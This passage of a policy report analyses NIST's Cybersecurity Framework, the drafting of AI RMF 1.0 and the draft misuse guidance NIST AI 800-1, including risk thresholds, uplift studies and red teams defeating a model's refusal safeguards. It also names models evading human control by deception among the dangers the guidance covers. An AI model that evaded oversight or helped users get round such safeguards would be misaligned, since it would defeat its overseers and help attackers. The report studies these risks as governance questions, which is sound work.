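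Trump canceled the task in *Executive Order 14306* (2025), signed on June 6, about three months before NIST's deadline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) confirms that the order removed the entire plan for minimum practices. The order also removed Biden's additions to the system under which software suppliers attest to their security, but it left the older system in place. It cut Biden's section on digital identity too, which included another guidance project for NIST.

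Trump's order does not mention the Cybersecurity Framework, but it told NIST to set up a consortium with industry on secure software, supplement its catalog of security controls with advice on installing updates, and revise its guide to software development. Trump also kept a plan to require security labels on internet-connected consumer devices that the government buys. The administration therefore had no general objection to NIST's cybersecurity guidance or to requirements on suppliers.

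An administration could still weaken the framework without changing its text. The 2014 act authorized no money, so NIST has to pay for this work from its other funds, and a cut in budget or staff could slow the supporting guides or the next revision. In *Rapid Reaction*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, asked who would carry out the tasks in Trump's order, and NIST was among the agencies it had in mind.

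NIST has nevertheless kept publishing material based on version 2.0. In January 2026 it was taking comments on a draft profile that adds priorities for AI systems to the framework's existing categories (Crowell & Moring, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, 2026). In August, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) reported a draft guide to using AI for analysis based on the framework. The next day, in *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), NIST announced the final version of another guide for users.

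Two more drafts followed in October. One, NIST (2026), reorganizes the agency's 2006 security handbook for executives to match the framework's general structure. The other, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), explains how to weigh technology risks against an organization's other risks and builds on the same six functions. Comments on it are open until December 7, 2026.

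The October work contains one sign of political influence. Version 2.0 of the framework listed artificial intelligence among the technology risks that organizations face, alongside privacy and supply chains. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin announcing the second October draft, gives a similar list with "super intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence. The White House had ordered that change of vocabulary. The new term appears in a publication built around the framework, but the framework's own functions did not change.

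### Why the framework has lasted

The 2014 statute is probably the weakest explanation for the Cybersecurity Framework's continuity across administrations. The administration ordered a revision of the AI RMF even though that framework has a stronger statute behind it. NIST AI 800-1 has no statutory basis.

Early adoption by companies is a more plausible explanation, because organizations that have built their security programs around a document will object if the government changes it abruptly. By February 2018, GAO had found that 12 of the 16 infrastructure sectors had reviewed the framework and written their own guidance where they thought it necessary. But none of the sector coordinating councils had measured how many organizations were using it. The company surveys came after Trump had endorsed the framework, so they can't show that widespread use persuaded him to endorse it.

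The AI RMF had a little less time than the Cybersecurity Framework to gain users before the presidency changed parties. The Cybersecurity Framework was almost three years old in January 2017, while the AI RMF was two years old in January 2025. Some companies and state legislatures had taken up the AI RMF by then, but there is no good measure of whether it had fewer committed users. NIST AI 800-1 was at a clear disadvantage because its second draft appeared in the month Biden left office, and companies had no final version to adopt.

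The framework also contains little that divides the parties. The 2014 act began as a bipartisan bill, and version 2.0 has no passages on misinformation, diversity or climate change, the subjects the administration told NIST to remove from the AI RMF in 2025. Congress made some controversy hard to avoid in the AI RMF by requiring it to define fairness and bias. NIST AI 800-1 is closer to the Cybersecurity Framework in this respect, since both parties want to stop terrorists and hostile governments from building weapons or attacking computer systems.

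Cybersecurity can still become contentious when the government proposes to require something. The framework's lack of thresholds may have helped it avoid this, because companies had no limit to lobby against and a new president had none to loosen. Trump's treatment of the Biden order fits this explanation, since he kept much of NIST's technical work but canceled the minimum practices. But the minimum practices project also differed from the framework in other ways. It was less than five months old, had no users, and would have led to purchasing rules, any of which could have made it easier to cancel.

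The lack of thresholds also can't explain why the two frameworks fared differently, because the AI RMF likewise leaves risk tolerance largely to its users. Of the four explanations, only partisan content clearly distinguishes the two frameworks. NIST AI 800-1 avoids most of that content, but it recommends that developers decide for themselves how much misuse risk would make them hold back a model. That advice comes closer to a threshold for release than anything in the Cybersecurity Framework.

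## How AI RMF 1.0 was written, and what it says about unacceptable risk

NIST modeled the drafting of the AI RMF on its work on the Cybersecurity Framework, consulting the public at each stage and then deciding the final text itself. Both frameworks let users decide how much risk to tolerate, but the AI RMF also advises organizations to stop developing an AI system whose risks are unacceptable, and the Cybersecurity Framework contains no similar advice.

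### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST began on July 29, 2021 by publishing a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It invited comments from companies, civil society groups, universities, standards bodies and governments at every level. Congress had not mentioned misuse in its instructions, but NIST wrote that the framework should consider harm from "misuses of the AI" as well as from intended uses. NIST first allowed three weeks for replies, then extended the deadline to September 15.

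Elham Tabassi, the NIST official who coordinated the work, promised that the first draft and later versions would be "based on stakeholder input", according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). The main steps, most of them listed in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), were:

- October 19–21, 2021: a first workshop, for which NIST summarized the replies to its request.
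- December 13, 2021: a concept paper, open for comment until January 25.
- March 17, 2022: a first draft, open for comment until April 29, with a second workshop at the end of March.
- August 18, 2022: a second draft, open for comment until September 29, with a third workshop in October.
- January 26, 2023: version 1.0.

### Who commented

NIST counts more than 240 contributing organizations, and its lists of written comments give some idea of who they were. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has 76 entries, which divide roughly as follows.

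| Type of commenter | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | Google, Microsoft, Mastercard, Northrop Grumman |
| Individuals and small groups of named people | 20 | |
| Trade associations | 12 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Technology Association |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 9 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Innocence Project |
| Universities and research associations | 4 | UC Berkeley, University of South Carolina |
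| Government bodies | 3 | Department of Veterans Affairs |
| Foreign technology associations | 2 | Telecommunications Technology Association |

Companies and trade associations account for half of the entries, and for about 45 percent of the 90 entries in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). These figures may understate the role of business, because some of the individuals probably work for companies.

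The main civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), appear only on the list of commenters for the second draft, after NIST had settled much of the structure. Neither draft's list includes a labor union or a state, local or tribal government, although NIST had invited such governments to take part. Among the leading AI developers, Google and Microsoft are on both lists, OpenAI is only on the first, DeepMind is only on the second, and Anthropic is on neither.

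Few specialists in catastrophic risk took part. In reply to the 2021 request, Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to contact AI safety researchers itself, and Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues, a group at UC Berkeley, asked it to cover global catastrophic risks. Berkeley researchers commented at every later stage. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, are listed as commenting on the first draft but not the second.

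### What the comments changed

NIST published the written comments it received, and some of their suggestions appear almost word for word in the final text. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked NIST to add abuse and misuse to a passage about adversarial use of a model, and NIST added "(or abuse or misuse)". NIST also adopted a clause that the Berkeley researchers wrote about tracking emergent risks. Other people may have asked for the same changes, but the close match in wording suggests that NIST worked from the Berkeley letter.

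Companies had similar success. Amazon Web Services (2022), Amazon's cloud computing business, asked NIST to delete a sentence about AI spreading bias far faster than traditional discrimination, complaining of its "alarmist tone". In the published version, reproduced in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST wrote only that AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases".

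Amazon also proposed a paragraph stating that the developer who supplies a model and the deployer who puts it to a particular use can see risk differently, and that the deployer is responsible for creating a trustworthy system. NIST used the first point almost verbatim but rejected the second. In the final text, everyone involved shares responsibility for designing, developing and deploying a trustworthy system. This matters for misuse because a developer that had handed all responsibility to its customers would have little reason to test what its model could help a criminal do.

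NIST also turned down larger requests. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2022) wanted "Misuse/Abuse" to be a separate characteristic, alongside safety and privacy, but NIST gave the subject only the brief parenthesis that Berkeley had suggested, in the section on security.

### The framework's parts

The first half of the AI RMF explains what NIST means by AI risk and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

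- valid and reliable: it does what its makers intended, and does so consistently;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from failures;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out how it works and who answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it produces its results and what they mean;
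- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over information about themselves;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

These characteristics can conflict, as when a method that protects privacy makes a system less accurate. NIST advises organizations to weigh them against each other for each use, and leaves the "precise threshold values" for measuring them to human judgment.

The second half divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organization's culture. Map means working out what a system is for, who might use it and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those problems and tracking them. Manage means prioritizing risks and responding to them. As in the Cybersecurity Framework, each function has categories and subcategories, and an organization can choose the ones it needs. NIST suggests starting with Govern and Map but does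 not require a particular order.

A hospital buying software to read X-rays might map the patients it will treat, measure how often the software misses a tumor in each group, and manage the risk by having a radiologist check every scan. NIST does not set a limit on how many tumors the software may miss.

### Risk tolerance and the advice to stop

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says that laws, industry norms and professional rules may set limits, and that where they don't, organizations should define a "reasonable" tolerance. In notes on the second draft, Chris McClean of Avanade, a consulting firm, had asked for simple guidance on how to do this, but the final section on tolerance offers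 none.

In AI RMF 1.0, NIST says that when an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can sufficiently manage the risks. Its examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

NIST revised this advice several times. The concept paper of December 2021 had a passage on catastrophic risk, which NIST left out of the first draft. In that draft, NIST wrote only that some risks might be unacceptable, in which case the question would be whether anyone should build the system "at all". The Centre for the Governance of AI asked NIST to restore the missing passage. *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (Chaudhari, 2022), another comment, made a similar case for covering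 unlikely disasters. At least some in industry were open to the idea of stopping a project. BSA, a software trade association, wanted senior executives to have a role in "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems.

NIST's second draft mentioned catastrophic risk and included advice to stop in "some cases" where a system presents "the highest risk". The Berkeley researchers asked NIST to keep both. It did, but with changes, and AI RMF 1.0 applies the advice to "unacceptable" risk instead. "The highest risk" is a relative standard, since every company has one system riskier than the rest, even if all of them are harmless. "Unacceptable" is an absolute standard and makes better sense as a reason to stop, although somebody still has to decide what is acceptable.

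The final version weakened the condition for resuming work. The second draft required developers to wait until they could sufficiently *mitigate*, or reduce, the risks, but the final version requires only that they can sufficiently *manage* them. NIST's 2021 request had defined managing a risk to include responding to it, and listed "accepting" it as a possible response. A developer could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by studying it and accepting it. NIST probably did not intend this reading, and the word "sufficiently" weakens the argument, but the earlier wording would have ruled it out. It isn't clear who asked for the change.

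NIST's refusal to prescribe a risk tolerance is hard to reconcile with its advice to stop when a risk is unacceptable. The more natural reading of that advice is that NIST regards all three of its examples as unacceptable, whatever the organization thinks. NIST would then be setting an upper limit on tolerance, though a vague one. The advice could also mean that each organization decides which risks are unacceptable, and that the examples only illustrate what it might decide. On that reading, the advice would add little, because an organization that finds a risk unacceptable has already decided not to take it.

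### A model that might help someone make a pathogen

Suppose a company finds that a model it is training gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. In a trial, novices who use the model complete more of the laboratory steps than novices who have only a search engine. Nobody has used the model to hurt anyone. To follow the AI RMF, the company has to work out whether a catastrophic risk is "present".

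AI RMF 1.0 defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but gives no formula for combining them. Suppose a company estimates that releasing an AI model would create a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people. Multiplying the two gives an average of ten deaths a year. A fleet of self-driving trucks that killed ten people every year would have the same average, but many people would consider the outbreak a more serious danger because society might not recover from the worst case. The company can't tell from the framework whether to give the worst case extra weight.

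"Present" is also too vague to help much. If it means any chance above zero, the company would have to stop work on almost every capable model. If it means a substantial chance, the company needs to know how large that chance must be and needs an estimate it can trust. The figure of 1 in 100,000 would depend on guesses about how many people want to cause an outbreak and how many of them would fail for other reasons. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use.

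NIST also doesn't specify who should make the decision. It refers to the risks that "the organization determines to be highest", so in practice the company would probably judge its own product. The company would earn the revenue from a release, while the people who might catch the virus would have no say in the decision. The ACLU (2022) had asked NIST to give more guidance on whether to build AI systems at all, and to acknowledge that organizations seeking profit have different incentives from the rest of society. Commenting on the first draft, McClean had argued that companies usually design their risk programs to catch threats to the company, so adding AI to those programs could lead them to ignore harm to everyone else. NIST still recommends including AI risk in a company's general risk management, though it defines harm to include harm to society and the planet.

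If the company decides to stop, it has to work out what stopping involves. Its staff can't develop better safeguards without continuing to work on the model, which might count as development. If the company has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it can't recall the copies other people have.

The company also needs to know when it can resume. Suppose it adds a filter that blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. That might stop a casual user, but a determined one could keep rewording the request until a version got past the filter. NIST sets no test for whether such a filter "sufficiently" manages the risk. One company could shelve the model while another released it with the filter, and both could plausibly claim to follow the AI RMF.

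NIST had good reasons not to settle these questions in 2023. It was writing for banks and hospitals as well as AI laboratories, and it acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk. Setting a numerical limit would have required better evidence than NIST had, and Congress had not asked it to set one. NIST also conceded that a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable" where people can't yet specify a tolerance, as seems to be the case in the virus example.

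### How much legitimacy the consultation provides

The AI RMF has a better claim to authority than a document written by officials alone because NIST invited anyone to comment, published the comments and visibly used them. Half of the listed commenters on the second draft were companies or trade associations, but NIST did not simply give them what they wanted. It kept the advice to stop when risk is unacceptable and refused to let developers pass all responsibility to their customers.

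Participating still took time. NIST made it easier by accepting comments by email and holding its second workshop online, with recordings, according to its *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). But each draft was open for comment for only about six weeks, and a useful response meant reading it closely and proposing new wording. The Berkeley researchers' letter on the second draft was their fourth submission. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, also commented repeatedly. An organization that pays people to follow policy can comment repeatedly far more easily than a tenants' group or a small clinic.

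The comments were also only advice. NIST says it "considered all suggestions", which doesn't commit it to accepting them or explaining why it rejected any. Readers can see that "mitigated" became "managed", but without a published reason they can't judge whether the change was justified. NIST also held "many small group meetings" during the drafting, and what people told it there is harder for outsiders to check than the letters.

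These objections matter more for risk tolerance than for missing risks or confusing definitions. A good suggestion about a missing risk or a definition is useful whoever makes it, but when deciding how much risk to tolerate, it matters whether the people in danger have a say. Most of those people had never heard of the consultation. NIST partly avoids this problem by refusing to set a tolerance, but that leaves the decision to developers, who have no public mandate either.

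The consultation on AI RMF 1.0 also does not protect the text from later changes. NIST planned a formal review with public input by 2028, after several years of experience with the framework, but the White House ordered a revision in 2025.

Evidence that the framework works would give it a stronger claim to authority. In the second draft, NIST predicted that using it from the start of a project should "dramatically increase" the likelihood of a more trustworthy system, but offered no measurements. No study seems to have established whether organizations that use the AI RMF cause less harm than similar ones that don't. Researchers could test this for common failures, such as biased hiring software, by comparing error rates at companies that do and don't use the framework. Comparing outcomes would reveal very little about catastrophic misuse, because it is so rare that a thousand companies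 could go years without a case, whether or not their precautions were any good.

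## The draft guidance on misuse of foundation models, NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 deals entirely with misuse, which AI RMF 1.0 covers only in a brief parenthesis. It is the closest NIST has come to advising developers on when a model is too dangerous to release. It covers foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of work. The language models behind chatbots are one example. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

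### The executive order behind the drafts

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish guidelines for testing AI models, especially "dual-use foundation models". The AI Safety Institute wrote the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST announced the draft on July 26, 2024, the last day allowed, and took comments until September 9, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

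The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, works in a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The parameter count is the only figure in the definition, and it measures a model's size rather than its danger. The model also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

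In a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, Biden separately told the institute to issue guidance on how developers should "test, evaluate, and manage risks" from these models. On January 15, 2025, NIST released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which cited both instructions. Five days later, President Trump took office and revoked the executive order.

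NIST did not withdraw the draft. It edited the announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on February 4, and the edited page still invites comments until March 15. The order that prompted the draft was therefore no longer in effect for most of the comment period.

The revocation removed the order's instruction to write the guidance but not NIST's power to do so. It did not itself cancel the memorandum, which was a separate instruction, although a president can cancel a memorandum just as easily. NIST had also cited its standing AI mandate in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. (Both drafts cite title 14 of the U.S. Code for the act, which is in title 15.) NIST had copied the order's definition into its own glossary, so the text would still make sense without the order. NIST could have finished the guidance in 2025 without new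 authority, but no statute required it to.

### Seven objectives for developers

In the January draft, NIST sets seven objectives and suggests 20 practices for reaching them. The practices are voluntary, and a developer may substitute others that work as well. The objectives are:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training a model, the developer forecasts its abilities from those of similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models. It lists the ways people might misuse the new model and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be.
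2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer works out which safeguards each dangerous ability calls for, and plans the staff, time and research it needs to have them ready.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary. The developer assesses how easily outsiders or its own employees could steal the model, and matches its security to that risk.
4. Measure misuse risk. The developer tests the model's abilities during and after training. It also has red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, try to get past the safeguards.
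5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments. The developer installs safeguards in proportion to the risk, assesses the risk that remains, and decides how widely to release the model and whether to delay.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse. After release, the developer watches for misuse, prepares for incidents and gives people a way to report problems. It promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays rewards for the flaws they find.
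7. Disclose misuse risk management practices. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, shares more detail with other companies where appropriate, and reports cases of misuse.

Much of this work depends on threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, what they would do with it, how the model would help and what harm would follow. One profile might describe a criminal gang that uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's software, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. A hostile government that used the same ability to spy on the hospital would need its own profile, because it has more skill and different aims. Profiles replace the vague question of whether a model is dangerous with narrower questions that a laboratory can test.

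NIST also asks developers to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. If an untrained person has a 2 percent chance of completing some dangerous task with a search engine and the AI models now available, and a 5 percent chance with a new model, the new model's marginal risk is three percentage points. This measure is sensible because withholding a model that only repeats publicly available information would not make anyone safer.

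Including other AI models in the baseline creates a problem. If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds one point to the untrained person's chances, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, although the models together have added ten. A company can also report a lower marginal risk because a careless competitor has already released a dangerous model. NIST tells developers to update their estimates as conditions change, but it does not fix a date for the baseline or ask anyone to track the total increase.

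### Where developers need a threshold

A developer that follows the January draft has to set many thresholds. NIST identifies each decision but gives no figure for the ones below.

| Decision | NIST's wording | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the guidance applies to a model | "high levels of performance" | Definition |
| Which safeguards an ability calls for | "organizational risk tolerances" | Practice 2.1 |
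| Whether theft would matter enough to guard against | "significantly increase misuse risk" | Practice 3.1 |
| When to resume development after a security problem | when the risk is "adequately managed" | Practice 3.2 |
| When to follow cheap tests with costly ones | "inconclusive or indicate a potential risk" | Practice 4.1 |
| Whether a red team is a fair match for real attackers | "adequately resourced" | Practice 4.2 |
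| When to rely on a safeguard | "evidence of safeguards' effectiveness" | Practice 5.1 |
| Whether to change or delay a release | "cannot be adequately managed" | Practice 5.3 |
| How much room to leave for error | "a larger margin of safety" for worse or less certain risks | Practice 5.3 |
| Which incidents to report | "define the category" | Practice 7.3 |
| When to withdraw a released model | "sufficiently extreme misuse risk" | Appendix B |
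| When to delay development altogether | safeguards "not sufficient to protect a model" | Appendix B |

Practice 2.1 affects most of the others, since a developer can't judge whether it has managed a risk "adequately" without knowing how much risk it will accept. NIST notes that the developer's tolerance may reflect its legal obligations. It also treats an increase in expected benefits as a reason to revisit the planned safeguards. The developer would usually estimate those benefits itself, so a company that expected a model to be more profitable or more useful could justify accepting more risk.

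Practice 3.2 contains NIST's firmest advice. A developer that relies partly on keeping a model secret to manage misuse should build it only when the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated". If the developer learns that the risk has grown, it should "adjust or halt further development". This advice applies before any release, when outsiders may not know the model exists. It doesn't cover a developer that plans to publish the model's weights for anyone to download, because that developer has no secret to protect, and its important decision is whether to release the model at all.

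### A biological weapon assessment under Appendix D

In Appendix D, NIST applies the guidance to chemical and biological weapons. Suppose a developer is training a model that gives good answers to questions about laboratory work.

The developer begins with threat profiles, and NIST provides plenty of material for them. It describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organized violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also suggests scenarios and lists the barriers an attacker faces, which can be technical, such as not knowing why an experiment failed; operational, such as lacking equipment; or motivational, such as believing the task is too hard to attempt. The developer chooses a lone actor with little expertise who wants to spread a known contagious virus. The developer doesn't need a threshold yet, but it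 has to decide for itself how many profiles are enough.

Under NIST's method, the developer next assesses the risk using three factors: how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to help the attacker overcome each barrier. Government agencies may be able to tell the developer more about real attackers. NIST admits that there have been too few attacks to give a good baseline, and it provides neither a probability that someone will attempt an attack nor a formula for combining the factors. The developer also has to decide what level of risk requires stronger safeguards.

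Testing is the most detailed part of the appendix. NIST suggests starting with large sets of automated questions, then moving on to expert reviews and uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who don't. It warns that leading models often match human experts on the easier tests, so high scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The most informative study would have novices work in a real laboratory on a harmless virus that presents similar technical problems. NIST advises the developer to test participants' skills in advance, prevent the two groups from sharing information and allow several attempts. It also recommends examining the best performers closely, because a few very successful novices could matter more than a small average gain.

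NIST says the study should be large enough to "rule out concerning effect sizes", but it does not say what size of effect is concerning. The developer has to make that judgment about risk before it can decide how many people to recruit. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed without the model. By common statistical standards, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. Detecting a rise to 15 percent takes nearly 700 in each group. A developer that worries only about large effects can run the smaller study, find no significant difference and release a model that another developer would have held back.

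A developer that can't afford a laboratory study can compare its model with one that others have already studied. In NIST's example, laboratory tests have shown that model A gives enough help with making viruses to cause concern. The developer of model B finds that B does significantly worse than A on questions about laboratory problems, and concludes that B's risk is manageable. But B could be much less helpful than A and still be dangerous, and NIST doesn't specify how far below A it must score for its risk to be considered manageable.

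Suppose the developer runs the full study and success rises from 10 to 20 percent. To choose safeguards, NIST sorts abilities by how useful they are for legitimate work. It classes laboratory assistance as "High-Impact Dual-Use", meaning many scientists need it but an attacker could do serious harm with it. NIST suggests that the developer might verify that users of such abilities belong to a recognized institution, and monitor them more closely. The developer therefore gives verified researchers full access and everyone else a version that refuses these requests. A red team then needs 40 hours to get the full laboratory help from the restricted version. NIST leaves it to the developer to decide whether that is enough protection.

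Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. NIST tells it to assess the remaining risk, allowing for a possible margin of safety, and to consider a smaller release or more time for testing if the risk is too high. When test results conflict, the developer should err on the side of caution. It should also record why it considered the risk acceptable. As under the AI RMF, two developers with identical results could reach opposite decisions. Outsiders could see from the records how each had reasoned, but NIST gives them no standard for judging which was right.

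### What NIST changed between the drafts

NIST set no limits in the July draft either, but it told developers to set their own. Practice 2.1 of that draft was to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", define a threshold for each threat profile and document the thresholds. In January NIST replaced this with advice to match abilities to safeguards and to "consider" the risk in light of the organization's tolerances.

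NIST made a similar change to its advice on theft. The July draft had a separate practice that called for developers to compare the predicted risk with their tolerance before building a more dangerous model, and to halt development until the risk of theft was within their thresholds. In January, NIST dropped that practice and moved the advice to halt into the practice on security measures, without the reference to thresholds. The security practice also gained the advice, previously part of the objective, to build a model that depends on secrecy only when the risk of theft is low enough.

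The advice on release also became weaker. In July the relevant practice was headed "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", and the developer had to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a release that failed this test. The January heading is "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments". NIST still mentions modifying or delaying the release, but no longer mentions canceling it.

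NIST also redefined the margin of safety. In the July draft, it was the gap between a model's estimated risk and the developer's limit. In the January draft, it was the gap between the estimated risk and the actual risk, which is an allowance for measurement error. A developer needs this allowance but must still compare the adjusted estimate with a limit.

NIST also weakened some standards of evidence. It had asked for "reliable evidence" that a safeguard works before a developer relied on it, but in January it asked only for "evidence". It had told developers to rely on outside experts for red teams, but then made independence one of several factors to consider.

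Other changes made the guidance more demanding or more useful. In July NIST had asked evaluators to test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task. In January it asked them to "maximize" performance, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve. It also added the advice on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and suggested requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights.

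Developers still need a risk limit under the January draft, because NIST suggests that they keep a record of each release, including evidence that its risks were "within the organization's risk tolerances". But NIST no longer tells them to write the limit down beforehand, so a company can wait for the test results and then choose a limit that its model already meets.

Both drafts carry the name of Biden's Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, so the Trump administration did not order these changes. NIST doesn't seem to have explained them. In its announcement of the January draft, NIST described five key updates, none of which was the removal of the thresholds.

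### The comments on the draft

NIST received comments on the July draft from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and it presents the January revisions partly as a response to those comments. NIST added appendices, put more emphasis on marginal risk, gave advice to other companies involved in supplying AI, such as cloud providers and app stores, and tried to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

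NIST changed how the guidance treats open models between the July and January drafts. The third objective was titled "Manage the risks of model theft" in July. In January, NIST changed it to protecting the model from unauthorized access and added "if necessary", since theft isn't a concern for weights that are already public. The July draft also warned in the main text that sharing weights can severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The January draft has a similar warning, but in an appendix table. Developers of open models had reason to welcome both changes, although they most need the warning.

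Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, had a different fear, that lawmakers would turn the draft practices into regulation without allowing for how hard some of them are to carry out. Lawmakers often use NIST's recommendations as a baseline for policy. This gives companies a reason to oppose thresholds even in voluntary guidance, because a legislator can copy a number into a bill much more easily than a phrase such as "adequately managed".

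SIIA also argued that publishing detailed information about safeguards could help attackers evade them. NIST partly addresses this objection in both drafts by advising developers to share only as much as they can without making the safeguards ineffective. But a developer could also use that exception to withhold embarrassing results. To prevent this, the developer could show the details to an independent evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusions. In the January draft, NIST encourages outside evaluation and says that developers may sometimes need to share sensitive information only with national security authorities.

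### Who should choose the limit

Leaving the limit to developers has practical advantages. A developer knows its own model and customers, and a tool for verified biologists may reasonably do things that a public chatbot should not. NIST also considered some of the measurements immature, as it had when writing the AI RMF. A numerical limit based on them could have been badly wrong, and companies might have treated anything just below it as safe.

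Like the Cybersecurity Framework, the draft sets no numerical limit, so a new president has none to loosen. But the choice of limit is still open to political influence, because the draft leaves it to companies, and an administration that prefers this can keep the text as it is.

The main argument against letting developers set their own limits is that they have a conflict of interest, as they do under the AI RMF. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one. Attackers also need only one model with a dangerous ability, so the least cautious company largely determines the risk for everyone, even if all the others withhold that ability.

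NIST could have reduced these problems without setting a common threshold. The July draft let each developer set its own threshold but told it to do so during planning, before most of the testing. If developers had also published their thresholds, outsiders could have compared them and seen when a company loosened its threshold to suit a new model. A reckless company could still have chosen a high threshold, but the choice would have been public. NIST avoided setting a common threshold because of its doubts about measurement, but those doubts don't explain why it stopped telling developers to set their own in advance.

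### The draft's status in December 2026

NIST AI 800-1 appears to be dormant. In 2024 MeriTalk reported that NIST expected to issue the final version later that year, but NIST published a second draft instead. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), which lists the AI Safety Institute's publications, was last updated on January 17, 2025, and still describes the document as a draft open for comment. There is no sign that NIST has since finished or formally withdrawn it.

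An agency can abandon a draft without announcing a decision or giving reasons, which leaves people who wanted the guidance with no decision to challenge. It isn't clear that anyone in the Trump administration ordered NIST to stop. The staff of the renamed center may simply have turned to other work.

NIST would have had to edit the draft before the new administration could publish it. The text cites Biden's revoked order, refers readers to his administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and names the AI Safety Institute on its cover. Removing these references would not have affected the technical advice. White House controls on guidance documents might have been a bigger obstacle.

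NIST has continued to work on how to test models. In early 2026 it sought comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that covers automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the aim is to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's (2026) March slides for its Visiting Committee included, in a list of its tasks, guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations.

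NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which CAISSI released on November 24, 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The similar number is not evidence that this draft replaces NIST AI 800-1, since NIST (2026) has also used the 2400 series for a list of attacks on AI systems.

The subjects of the two drafts are a better guide to how they are related. Uplift studies were one part of NIST AI 800-1, mainly in the objective on measurement and in Appendix D, where NIST called them generally more reliable than expert reviews for judging what people could do with a model. SP 2400-801 continues that part, whether or not NIST regards it as a formal successor. Its guidance on evaluating uplift does not replace most of the rest, such as the advice on preventing theft, deciding on a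 release or monitoring misuse afterward. NIST has separately announced practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, whereas the incident advice in NIST AI 800-1 concerned misuse after release.

If NIST finishes SP 2400-801, developers may have better methods for measuring how much a model helps an attacker. They would still have no final NIST guidance on how much help should delay a release. In 2026, the NSA, not NIST, gained a role in setting thresholds.

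## How White House controls on guidance documents apply to NIST AI 800-1

The Secretary of Commerce can order NIST to change or shelve NIST AI 800-1 without following any special procedure. Presidents have also imposed controls on guidance documents across the government. Most of these are run by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the Office of Management and Budget that reviews important rules before agencies publish them. If these controls cover NIST AI 800-1, White House staff could hold up a final version even if NIST and the Secretary both wanted to publish it. But the controls were designed mainly for regulators, and it is unclear how far they apply to NIST, which regulates nobody.

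### The 2007 bulletin and "significant" guidance

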